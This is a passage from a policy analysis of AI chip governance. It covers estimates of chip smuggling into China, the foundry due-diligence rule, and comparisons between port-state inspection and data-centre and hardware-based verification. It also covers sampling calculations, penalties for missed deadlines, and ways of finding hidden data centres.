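American export controls are the best available test of these chokepoints. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is about 3% of the world's computing capacity at the time and roughly a third of China's.

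Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. One starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch reduces this number because courts haven't tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scales the reduced number up to cover undiscovered schemes, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, with a range of 10% to 80%. This estimate comes to about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

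The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each handles. For 2024, Epoch assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. After adjusting for chips that bypass these sellers, Epoch estimates a total of about 700,000 chips for the whole period.

The two results are close, but both have enormous ranges, so their agreement offers limited reassurance. The assumed detection rate comes partly from figures on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The count of sellers follows earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, which put the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's estimate of about 450,000 H100-equivalents over two years also builds on that work. All three estimates therefore rely on the same patchy evidence about Chinese sellers. Some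 of it comes from 132 online listings that CNAS (2025) found, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s if the sellers were telling the truth.

Customs records provide a more independent check on the scale of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference were all AI servers, priced like those in the largest indictment, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the difference may come from ordinary servers or poor record-keeping, but its size suggests that smuggling is more than a small trade in single chips.

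The known cases also support this. Two alleged schemes account for nearly 90% of the capacity in the allegations, one involving employees of the server builder Super Micro and the other the cloud company Megaspeed. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted equipment equal to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Large schemes are easier to notice, so the true share of small resellers is probably higher. Even so, a regulator with few staff would do well to start with the large buyers.

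### The TSMC chips that reached Huawei

The most damaging leak may have happened at the most concentrated stage of the supply chain. American sanctions prevented TSMC from making chips for Huawei. TechSpot, summarising Reuters, reports that Huawei then gave its designs to Sophgo, a Chinese chip-design company, which passed them to TSMC. This came to light in 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a TSMC die inside (Claims Journal, 2025). TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China its more advanced AI chips.

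*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies. If these were single dies, they would be enough for about a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, which use two each. Epoch AI's figures imply that a 910C is worth about 0.8 H100-equivalents and that 80% survive packaging. The dies would then have supplied about 640,000 H100-equivalents, almost as much as the middle estimate for all the finished chips smuggled through 2025. This calculation is rough, and Huawei also needed foreign memory to use the dies, but it shows how much computing power can get past controls when one customer deceives one manufacturer.

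TSMC had complete physical control of the chips but still sent them to the wrong place because it didn't know whose design it was making. A private laboratory discovered the mistake after Huawei had already built the chips into products. The Japan Times (2025) reported in April that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Commerce hadn't imposed a fine of that size by February 2026, when it called Applied Materials' $252 million penalty its second-highest ever.

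### What the foundry due-diligence rule changed

Commerce responded with a rule for foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that earlier guidance told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. A dishonest designer could order a die just below that transistor count and have another company package it into something more powerful. Foundries couldn't easily check for this because contracts could forbid them to analyse the design file, and design files are hard to judge.

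Since 31 January 2025, the foundry due diligence rule has required foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a finer one, is a controlled data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption if Commerce trusts the designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company packages the chip and confirms that it has fewer transistors than a set limit. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* puts the limit at about 30 to 40 billion, depending on the memory and the year. The foundry knows which process it used and can check the transistor count with the packaging company, so a designer can no longer gain much by making false claims about performance.

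Commerce phased in the vetting of designers. Designers based in Taiwan or certain allied countries, with no parent company in China or another embargoed country, got temporary status if they agreed to supply information for the foundry to report. They had until 13 April 2026 to apply for full approval. A week before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026. A designer that applies on the last day keeps its temporary status for another 180 days, until 29 June 2027. Since a deadline for filing an application slipped by eight months, deadlines for changing hardware will probably slip by more.

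CSIS judges that this rule and the wider chip export framework issued alongside it closed most of the loopholes Chinese companies had used. It doubts that Commerce has enough staff to check all the reports, and expects foundries to do most of the work. A former TSMC lawyer, who would be familiar with that work, co-wrote the analysis. The rule's current strength is also less certain, because it relied on a worldwide licence requirement in the wider framework, which Commerce removed in November 2026.

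A chip standard could borrow the basic method. TSMC can't be expected to judge a customer's security design, but it can easily refuse an order that lacks a certificate. A laboratory would certify each design, the foundry would make only certified designs, and the packaging plant would confirm that every finished chip gives a valid signed reply. Commerce's rule also covers many phone and computer chips, so a standard would need a quick way to clear those.

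### How long the leverage lasts

China's own production already lies outside this system. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, equal to about 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's computing output. Memory is the main limit, since only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips would use Chinese HBM and half of the total would use slower memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would be around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a separate estimate that Huawei will make 1% to 2% as much advanced AI capacity as the United States in 2026.

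Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic about China and expects its AI processors to become free of foreign constraints in 2027 or 2028. It cites Huawei's revenue from AI processors, which grew almost fourteen-fold between late 2023 and late 2025. But much of Huawei's production in those years used TSMC dies and Korean memory, so the growth is weak evidence of what China can make alone.

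Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's is a good measure of commercial competition but a poor one for enforcement. Huawei's 2026 production would exceed the middle estimate of all the AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Linked together and running at the speeds the Scher draft assumes for H100s, the equivalent number of H100s could perform 10²⁷ operations in about two weeks. Huawei's chips would take longer in practice because its software is less mature. Even so, a standard that covered only American and allied designs would leave out enough computing capacity to exceed any of the proposed training limits.

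Advance notice weakens the leverage too. The United States announced controls on HBM in December 2024, and Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by the time the controls took effect, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips and expected to last into 2026. A few months of buying therefore delayed the controls' effect by more than a year. A standard that gives manufacturers time to adapt should count their stocks of components or set a final date for using them.

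The position after 2030 is much less certain. Epoch expects China to remain without its own EUV machines until then, which leaves its main foundry, SMIC, able to pack transistors only about half as densely as TSMC. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking layers of logic, starting with its 2030 AI chip. Export controls don't cover most of the bonding tools this needs. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading supplier of those tools, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, not far below the world's stock at the end of 2025.

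Chip factories may also become easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today because of its size and complexity, but as better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model, simpler chips from a smaller factory might be enough. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* therefore recommend stricter limits on selling chip-making equipment than on selling chips. A chip is useful for a few years, but a country that joined the treaty could build a chip industry with imported equipment and then withdraw.

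### Do controls create their own competitors?

The fear that tracking rules would send buyers to other suppliers is part of a wider argument that tight controls reduce the leverage of those who impose them. CSIS notes that Beijing has used earlier controls to justify large investments in domestic chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads. Some market evidence also supports the argument. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, after official Nvidia exports paused.

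Controls can also provoke retaliation at a chokepoint that another country controls. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that China cut off supplies of rare-earth minerals and magnets to the United States. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that sales of Nvidia chips to China had to resume to restore those supplies.

The usual reply is that Chinese chip makers lack equipment and memory more than they lack customers. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Epoch AI's account of the memory shortage supports his claim about Huawei. When every available HBM stack already has a buyer, driving more customers to Huawei doesn't produce more chips. Customers don't guarantee good products either. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, with Huawei's engineers on site, but couldn't complete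 a run and went back to Nvidia.

This reply is convincing for the next few years but weaker after that. Extra revenue can pay for memory factories, and developers who must use Huawei's chips will help improve its software. Epoch AI expects Huawei's main limit to start shifting from memory supply to chip performance by 2028. Nobody can say how much of this China would have done without controls, since it already had strong reasons to build its own chips.

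A shared standard would create less of this pressure than an export ban, because Chinese companies could still buy foreign chips that met it. Chips made in China would also have to meet the standard. China's supply chain is concentrated too. Huawei produces about 80% of the country's domestic AI computing capacity, CXMT makes most of the country's HBM, and SMIC makes its most advanced logic chips. The Chinese government could enforce a standard at those three companies about as easily as other governments could at TSMC and the Korean memory makers, but no other government could enforce it there.

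## How does hardware-based verification differ from inspection at ports?

Port inspectors can check a ship repeatedly for as long as it trades, but customs officers usually get one chance to check an accelerator, while it is still in its box. They can identify the chip, count how many are in the shipment and see the declared destination, but they cannot establish how anyone will use it. Checks built into the hardware can cover the years after delivery, and inspectors at data centres can test whether the chips' responses are genuine.

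### How port state control works

A ship's flag state is mainly responsible for its condition. IMO's *Port State Control* describes inspection by foreign ports as a "second line of defence". The inspector first checks that the ship's certificates are valid, and normally stops there. The inspector needs "clear grounds" for a closer inspection, such as equipment that doesn't match its certificate or a crew that doesn't know basic safety procedures. If the ship has serious defects, the port can detain it until the owner fixes them.

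Nine regional agreements coordinate these inspections, and the United States runs its own system. The Paris MoU covers Europe and the North Atlantic and sets the interval between inspections by risk. According to its *Selection scheme*, a high-risk ship is due five to six months after its last inspection, a standard-risk ship after 10 to 12 months and a low-risk ship after 24 to 36 months. Ports must inspect an overdue ship at its next call, according to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Inspection intervals*. Under the authority's *Ship risk profile*, a ship qualifies as low-risk only if its flag state, certifier and shipping company all have good records and no inspection in the past three years found more than five defects.

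Paris MoU inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and detained ships in 688 of them, or 4.18%, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They found at least one defect in 60% of inspections, so most inspections that found defects didn't lead to detention. They also banned 19 ships from their ports. Asia-Pacific authorities carried out 35,546 inspections and detained ships in 1,255 of them, or 3.53%, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. They inspected about two-thirds of the 30,046 ships that visited. The U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) gives 8,999 safety examinations and a detention rate of 0.85%.

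These rates don't show what share of ships break the rules, because inspectors concentrate on ships they suspect. About 41% of the Asia-Pacific inspections were of high-risk ships. Past records do seem useful for choosing which ships to inspect. Between 2023 and 2025, 32% of Paris MoU inspections of ships registered in Cameroon led to detention, compared with 1.3% for ships registered in Norway.

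Inspectors' findings also depend on what they look for. From September to November 2025, inspectors under the Paris and Tokyo agreements ran a joint campaign on ballast water. Those under the Tokyo agreement recorded three times as many ballast-water defects in 2025 as in 2024, and the most common ones involved the operation of treatment systems. Many of these defects probably existed before the campaign, on ships whose certificates were in order.

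Ports also depend on one another's records, and politics can disrupt that sharing. The Tokyo MOU keeps its central database in Moscow, under Russia's transport ministry. The Paris MoU suspended Russia's membership in May 2022, and the link between the two regions' databases is also suspended. A shared register of chips would face the same risk, so each member should hold a full copy.

Port state control can't reach ships that stay out of port. The Paris MoU reports that its members increasingly face ships operating outside legitimate oversight, some of which pass along the members' coasts without stopping.

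### What customs can and can't check

A standard-risk ship that trades in Europe for 25 years will be inspected about 25 times, but a chip with a working life of five years may cross only one border, in its first few weeks.

Accelerators are also small for their value. The 100 H100s that fit in one shipping container cost about $3 million. Officers who open the right box can check that the chips match the declared model, count them and read their serial numbers. They can check the buyer's name against a list of banned companies. But they can't tell whether the buyer will resell the chips next month, rent them to someone else or use them for a forbidden training run.

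A smuggled chip crosses a second border, which gives customs another chance to find it, but by then the smuggler has usually changed the label and the paperwork. Customs records can later point to a problem, as the gap between Malaysia's and China's figures for server shipments did, but they do not identify the missing machines.

Customs also lacks a penalty as strong as detaining a ship, which helped enforce the tanker rules that Mitchell studied. An officer can hold a shipment of chips but has no power over chips already delivered. The nearest equivalent is to hold the buyer's next order. That could be effective against a company that is expanding quickly, since it has to import more chips every few months. It would have much less effect on a buyer that already had enough chips.

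### Border checks in practice

#### The American container-scanning law

A 2007 US law shows how hard it is to check everything. It bars any container loaded at a foreign port from entering the country unless it was scanned there with imaging and radiation-detection equipment. The statute, published on govinfo, set a deadline of 1 July 2012 but let the government extend it two years at a time.

The Department of Homeland Security used this power before the deadline arrived. In May 2012 its secretary, Janet Napolitano, told Congress that going ahead would seriously disrupt trade and that foreign ports didn't have the space, according to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*. The department postponed the requirement again in 2014, and FreightWaves' *U.S. lawmakers say with new technology, it’s time to inspect all inbound* reports a third postponement in 2016.

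Full scanning would have done little to enforce a chip standard. Detectors can find nuclear material by its radiation, but a boxed accelerator emits none. An image might show that a crate held servers, but probably not which chips were in them. Customs would do better to use licences and shipping records to choose which crates to open.

#### Laboratory tests for chips going to China

American officials have chosen a narrower check for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets exporters apply to sell these chips to China if an independent laboratory reviews every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale. It checks the chips' processing speed, memory size, memory bandwidth and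 links to other chips against the figures in the licence application.

The laboratory can test a representative sample that it chooses itself from each batch. This is enough to check performance, since chips of the same model should be nearly identical. But a register of identity keys needs an entry for every chip, so the manufacturer would have to create the entries at the factory.

The rule covers later use mainly through paperwork. The exporter must describe security at the site and confirm that the chips aren't for military users. It must also list any remote customers from China, Russia and six other places. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will routinely check such statements but doesn't specify how. The rule doesn't require the chips to transmit any information after delivery. None of the approved chips had shipped as of May 2026, so the test had no track record.

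#### China's checks on Nvidia chips

China has used its ports to keep out chips that the United States was willing to sell. In October 2025 it sent customs officers to major ports to check semiconductor shipments, according to unnamed sources in the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*. The officers first looked for two Nvidia products designed to comply with American export rules, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. One source said they later extended the checks to smuggled high-end chips. The Standard's *China tightens checks on Nvidia AI chips at major ports FT reports* adds that Beijing wanted to promote its own chip makers.

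Before this, Chinese customs had done little to stop chip imports as long as somebody paid the duty, the Financial Times reports. The newspaper had found that smugglers sold at least $1 billion of Nvidia's best chips in China in three months of 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips.

If the report is right, customs officers' instructions mattered more than their technical ability. An importing government can search for chips it wants to keep out and ignore those it wants to let in. This is a serious weakness in an agreement between rivals, because the government controlling the port may be the one other members suspect. Those members would learn more from checks at the factory or before export.

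### Inspection at the data centre

Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to check exported chips after delivery, and think the United States could introduce all of them in about a year. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive, labour-intensive and costly. These ratings are based on their own judgement rather than on tests.

Before a visit, the operator would send the inspector a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who would be present. The inspector would then compare a random sample of chips with the list, take photographs and report any differences. Commerce's export records show what a company has received over time, not what is in the building now, so operators would have to keep an up-to-date inventory. Even without one, an inspector might notice that a building was much too small for the chips its owner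 claimed to have.

Dummy hardware can fool inspectors who rely on appearances. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that three men linked to Super Micro staged thousands of dummy servers for company auditors, and reused some for a Commerce Department inspection, after the real ones had gone to China. One of the men pleaded guilty in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026), while the company's co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

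Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the identity of the staff they meet, look for signs that someone has moved a label and check that the equipment works. They suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming with a signed reply from a running chip. A dummy server could carry a real label but couldn't produce that reply.

Staffing limits how often inspectors can visit. The US government requested $450 million for the whole Bureau of Industry and Security in 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would close its resource gap. They propose that approved private auditors do some of the work. An auditor whom the operator chooses and pays might be reluctant to report problems, so having the regulator assign auditors would be safer.

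#### Inspection by video

Fixed cameras can watch a site between visits. The IAEA uses cameras in tamper-indicating cases to monitor nuclear material, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remotely controlled cameras at test stands for missile engines. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras that store an identity key in their hardware, as accelerators do. Each camera should be in view of another, which would record anyone tampering with it. Laser scanners could also detect movement around the racks, so a forger would have to deceive a second system.

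If fixed cameras aren't practical, an auditor could direct staff around the building over a live video link, perhaps asking them to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Unexpected instructions make it harder to pass off an old recording as live, but AI-generated video could still deceive the auditor. Avellar and Grunewald rate both video methods as only moderately effective.

An auditor could strengthen a video check by having staff unplug a server on camera and checking whether its chips stop responding. If they keep responding, their keys must be in use somewhere else.

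#### Random return requests

A regulator could require owners to send in a sample of their chips instead of inspecting them on site. Avellar and Grunewald propose choosing serial numbers at random from a central register and giving each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would check it and return it. A missing or late chip would lead to an investigation. The idea is new to export control, and they rate it as highly effective.

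They expect the extra work to be small, because data centres already replace faulty chips. At one American supercomputing centre, technicians replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 accelerators a year. But the burden depends on how the regulator spreads the requests. If it asked for 300 chips from a national stock of a million, few owners would notice. A single site with 20,000 chips would normally replace about 90 a year at that rate, so 300 requests would more than quadruple the work. In newer racks, several accelerators may share one liquid-cooled tray, so the owner might have to send the whole tray.

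Returning a chip by the short deadline also doesn't prove where it was kept, because a smuggler could fly a few requested chips back in time. A flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours. The smuggler would risk getting caught on each trip, and a regulator could make evasion harder by requiring the chip to answer a timing check within an hour of the request. Spare chips in storage are probably the best targets for return requests, because they can't answer a timing check until someone installs them and can be sent without taking a server apart.

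Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a swapped serial number or a replica. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### How many chips an inspector needs to check

Suppose an operator has declared 20,000 chips, but 1% of them, or 200, are missing. If an inspector picks one at random, there is a 99% chance it will be present. The chance that all of *n* random picks will be present is about 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is about 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For 300 picks, this is about 95%.

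| Share of chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance of finding one with 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% |

If a given percentage of chips is missing, the number of checks needed to notice hardly depends on the size of the total stock. With 1% of a million chips missing, about 300 checks would give an inspector a 95% chance of noticing, so sampling is very efficient for a large owner. But 1% of a million is 10,000 chips, enough for a substantial secret cluster. For a treaty, the number of missing chips might matter more than the percentage. Losing 17 H100s would be just enough to exceed the Scher draft's limit. To have a 95% chance of noticing that loss at a site with 20,000, an inspector would have to check about 3,200 of them.

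The sampled chips also need to come from many different servers. Chips usually leave in whole servers, so checking all eight chips in one server gives little more information than checking one of them. If 1% of the servers were missing, an inspector who checked all 304 chips in 38 servers would have only about a 32% chance of finding a gap. Checking one chip in each of 300 servers would raise that chance to 95%. At ten minutes per check, the 300 checks would take 50 hours, or ten hours each for a team of five.

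These figures assume that the inspector always recognises a missing chip. If half the dummy servers passed inspection, only 0.5% of chips would be detectably missing when 1% were actually missing, and the chance of finding a missing chip with 300 checks would fall to 78%. If every dummy passed, no number of checks would help. A reliable test of each chip can therefore improve detection more than a larger sample.

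The operator also mustn't know in advance which chips will be checked, or it could borrow them from another site. The inspector should choose the serial numbers after arriving, and visit the same owner's nearby sites on the same day. One missing chip doesn't prove smuggling, since it might be out for repair, but it would justify checking a larger sample.

### Border, site and hardware checks compared

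| | Border check | Site inspection | Hardware check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before or during shipment | Usually after installation | While the chip is on and connected |
| Frequency | Usually once | Every few months or years; video can be continuous | Daily or more often |
| What it can show | Model, number, declared buyer and destination | Serial numbers, working equipment and cabling | Identity, firmware and maximum distance from a server; full workload records need more research |
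| Cost | Low for selected shipments, high for every container | High, mainly for staff and travel | Low per chip; up to about $12.5 million a year for timing servers |
| Intrusiveness | Low | High for visits, moderate for video | Low for location, higher for records of use |
| What can deceive it | False papers, new labels and front companies | Dummy servers, moved stickers, borrowed chips and false video | Extracted keys, compromised servers and unusually fast private links |
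| Power to stop use | Can hold a shipment but not a delivered chip | None, unless inspectors may seal or disconnect equipment | None for timing or attestation; offline licensing can stop the chip |

### Which combination covers which gap

Chips can't reply in the weeks before they are installed, but border records can help cover this gap by starting the 90-day deadline suggested earlier. Suppose a manufacturer records the identity keys of 20,000 chips and ships them to a data centre in Malaysia. If 19,800 reply by the deadline, the regulator knows which 200 to ask about. Inspecting 300 of the chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 200.

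The operator might explain that 150 of the 200 chips are spares and 50 are broken. The regulator could ask the operator to return some spares and have an auditor watch by video as staff installed others. Broken chips are harder to check because they may be unable to sign a reply. The manufacturer could examine them before supplying replacements, and would keep them so that nobody could count the same broken chip twice.

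The 19,800 chips that replied need a different check, since some of the replies could come from extracted keys. The inspector should unplug the servers holding a sample of these chips and confirm that the replies stop. A company with a good record needs this visit only occasionally. Regulators could copy the ports' risk-based intervals and inspect a new reseller's cluster every six months, but an established cloud company's every two or three years. Unexplained delays or chips that don't reply could count as "clear grounds" for an earlier visit.

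A rule on how chips are used would also need the power meters, network taps or workload certificates described earlier, and inspectors to confirm that nobody had bypassed them. Refusing the next shipment would penalise only owners who wanted more chips, so the regulator might need offline licensing to penalise the others.

All these checks start from a list of declared chips or sites. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early inspections concentrated on particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began to use a much wider range of information about each country. Chip inspectors could get some of that information from border records. If a country had imported 100,000 chips but declared only 80,000, it would have to explain the difference.

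That comparison fails when a country makes its own chips, because those chips never cross a border. Factory production records would have to replace customs records, and foreign inspectors would need access to the chip plants as well as the data centres.

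## What can be done about missed deadlines, hidden equipment and states outside the agreement?

Koopmanschap and Barten analyse how to detect violations, such as an owner having 400 unmodified chips, but don't specify what response would deter them. A sensible response depends on whether the operator is late, the owner is hiding the chips, or the chips are in a state that never joined the agreement. A penalty that suits one of these cases can be useless or dangerous in another.

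### When an operator misses a deadline

If a monitoring device costs $1,500 per chip to buy and fit, the operator of the 20,000-accelerator site described earlier saves $30 million by never installing them. A penalty has to outweigh that saving, but one that disrupts the site could also harm innocent users of other services it may run, such as hospital records or a payment system.

An extension is fair when nobody could have met the deadline, for example because inspectors approved the device a year late. When states gave shipowners two more years to fit ballast-water systems, owners who had never placed an order benefited too. A chip regulator could ask for proof of an order, limit each extension to six months, and require slower network links or a resident inspector during the extension.

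The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, restricts exports by countries that miss a deadline. Under *Article 4A*, published by the UN Environment Programme, a country that can't stop producing a chemical on time, despite taking all practicable steps, must ban exports of its used and recycled stocks of that chemical, except for destruction. A similar rule could let a late data centre keep running its old chips but not sell or move them, so that the delay wouldn't spread unmodified chips to unmonitored places.

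Fines leave the service running, but they have to be large. The maximum fine under the German data-centre law, €100,000, would be well under 1% of what this operator saves. A fine of $5 a day for each unmodified chip would reach $1,500 per chip after 300 days, and would stop growing once technicians fitted that chip's device. Fines do little against a state-owned data centre, because the government would be paying itself.

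Refusing to sell new chips penalises only owners who want more. Refusing repairs works slowly, because at the replacement rate of the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, the site would lose only about 90 chips in a year. Manufacturers should keep supplying security updates even to owners who are refused chips and repairs. Otherwise a hospital's data could be left on servers with known flaws because the data centre's owner missed a deadline.

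A data centre's operating licence could also lapse, as a ship's certificate does. With a legal licence, an official can still review the case before anything stops and warn customers months ahead.

A supervised shutdown needs more preparation. The operator would list the services on each server and give customers time to move the essential ones. It would then switch the servers off in groups while inspectors watched the site's power use fall. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* would require inspectors or approved devices to keep confirming that the chips were off. If a $30,000 chip loses its value evenly over five years, each idle day costs the owner about $16 a chip, or $330,000 for the whole site. This penalty is severe for missing a deadline but reasonable for refusing to admit inspectors.

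| Response | Proportionate? | Reversible? | Safe for hospitals and other users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional extension | Yes, if the operator tried to comply | Yes | Yes |
| Daily fine per chip | Yes, because it grows with the delay | Yes, by repayment | Usually, unless the operator goes bankrupt |
| No new chips | Depends on how fast the owner is growing | Yes, though new orders take time | Usually |
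| No repairs | Weak at first | Yes | Only if security updates continue |
| Lapse of legal licence | Yes, after a long delay | Yes, once the work is done | Only if customers have time to move |
| Supervised shutdown | Only for prolonged refusal or serious danger | Yes, if the chips stay intact | Only after essential services have moved |

Separating AI chips from other computers makes a shutdown safer, because a hospital's records can stay online. Separation doesn't help if the hospital uses the AI chips themselves, for example to read scans.

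### Why automatic shutdown needs several approvals

Under offline licensing, a chip stops working when its permit expires, without an inspector's involvement or any warning to a hospital that relies on it. Onni Aarne and James Petrie examine who should control such a mechanism in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. If every chip needs a new set of rules every three months, and every approving state must sign them, all the chips lock when the states can't agree on the next set. A state that had secretly found a way around the lock could also refuse to sign in order to stop everyone's chips except its own.

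Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers extend the existing rules, but it is hard to choose how many. If one signature is enough, a state can sign a stricter rule in public and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. If an extension needs two signatures out of three, any two states can withhold theirs and make demands of the third. Signing devices that put a serial number on everything they sign might prevent secret extensions, though nobody has worked out the details.

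Aarne and Petrie also suggest a fallback for chips whose rules have expired. Small clusters could still run anything, and larger ones could continue work that the authorities had already approved, such as running a model that had passed its safety checks. A hospital could then keep reading scans while a training run in the same building stopped. They expect this fallback to be very hard to build into early versions. Until it exists, when a permit expires on a chip that serves a hospital, an inspector should visit the site before the chip is stopped.

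However, human decisions take time. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The treaty's council can then order extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. The 20,000-chip site could pass the treaty's training limit in about 14 hours. One compromise would be a temporary halt that needs the signatures of several governments and lapses after a few days unless the council confirms it.

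### Finding hidden equipment

A regulator can penalise missed deadlines only if it knows where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody has tried to disguise them. Smaller data centres are much harder to detect.

Cooling equipment is the main clue to a hidden data centre. A 10-megawatt site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large chiller plants or an array of cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so an array beside a small building stands out. A 1-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 100 kilowatts, a site's cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

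The 10-megawatt figure comes from one test of software that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres. The software found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites is a very small sample, and software that could find half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The test also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

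Electricity records can narrow the search, but many other customers draw a steady 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that size, which is probably too low. Other such customers include smelters, paper mills and 137 known American cryptocurrency mines. An owner who generates power on site doesn't appear in the utility's records.

#### Deliberate concealment

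Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is trying to hide them, although they think the upper end would be difficult. At the speeds the Scher draft assumes, 100,000 H100s would take about four months to reach 10²⁷ operations, the highest proposed training limit.

This range is a judgement, and they describe it as highly uncertain. They also give a rough ceiling of about a million H100-equivalents for any hidden cluster. Of the 4.5 million that Epoch AI couldn't trace to an owner at the end of 2025, they expect further work to account for all but about that many. The remaining chips probably belong to many different owners, so a hidden cluster would probably be smaller than the ceiling. But the ceiling rises with the total stock of chips. If the same 5% of the stock were unaccounted for at the start of 2028, the ceiling would be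 about six million.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but large training runs currently need extensive hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult there. A mine would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary industrial building would be easier still, since deliveries and staff would attract little attention. An industrial building may be easier to detect than an underwater site once it is running, but construction at sea is much harder to hide. Inspectors should therefore probably pay more attention to ordinary industrial buildings than to underwater sites.

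Seismic sensors might pick up vibrations from an underground site's cooling equipment, but they have to be nearby, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. A site's external network traffic reveals little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster.

People and suppliers may be better sources. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and that suppliers' records could show where these went. They also suggest checking declared data centres for hidden rooms. Intelligence agencies could watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour, or for companies that look like fronts. The draft treaty would encourage whistleblowers by voiding confidentiality agreements that stop them reporting violations and by offering asylum to them and their families.

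#### From suspicion to inspection

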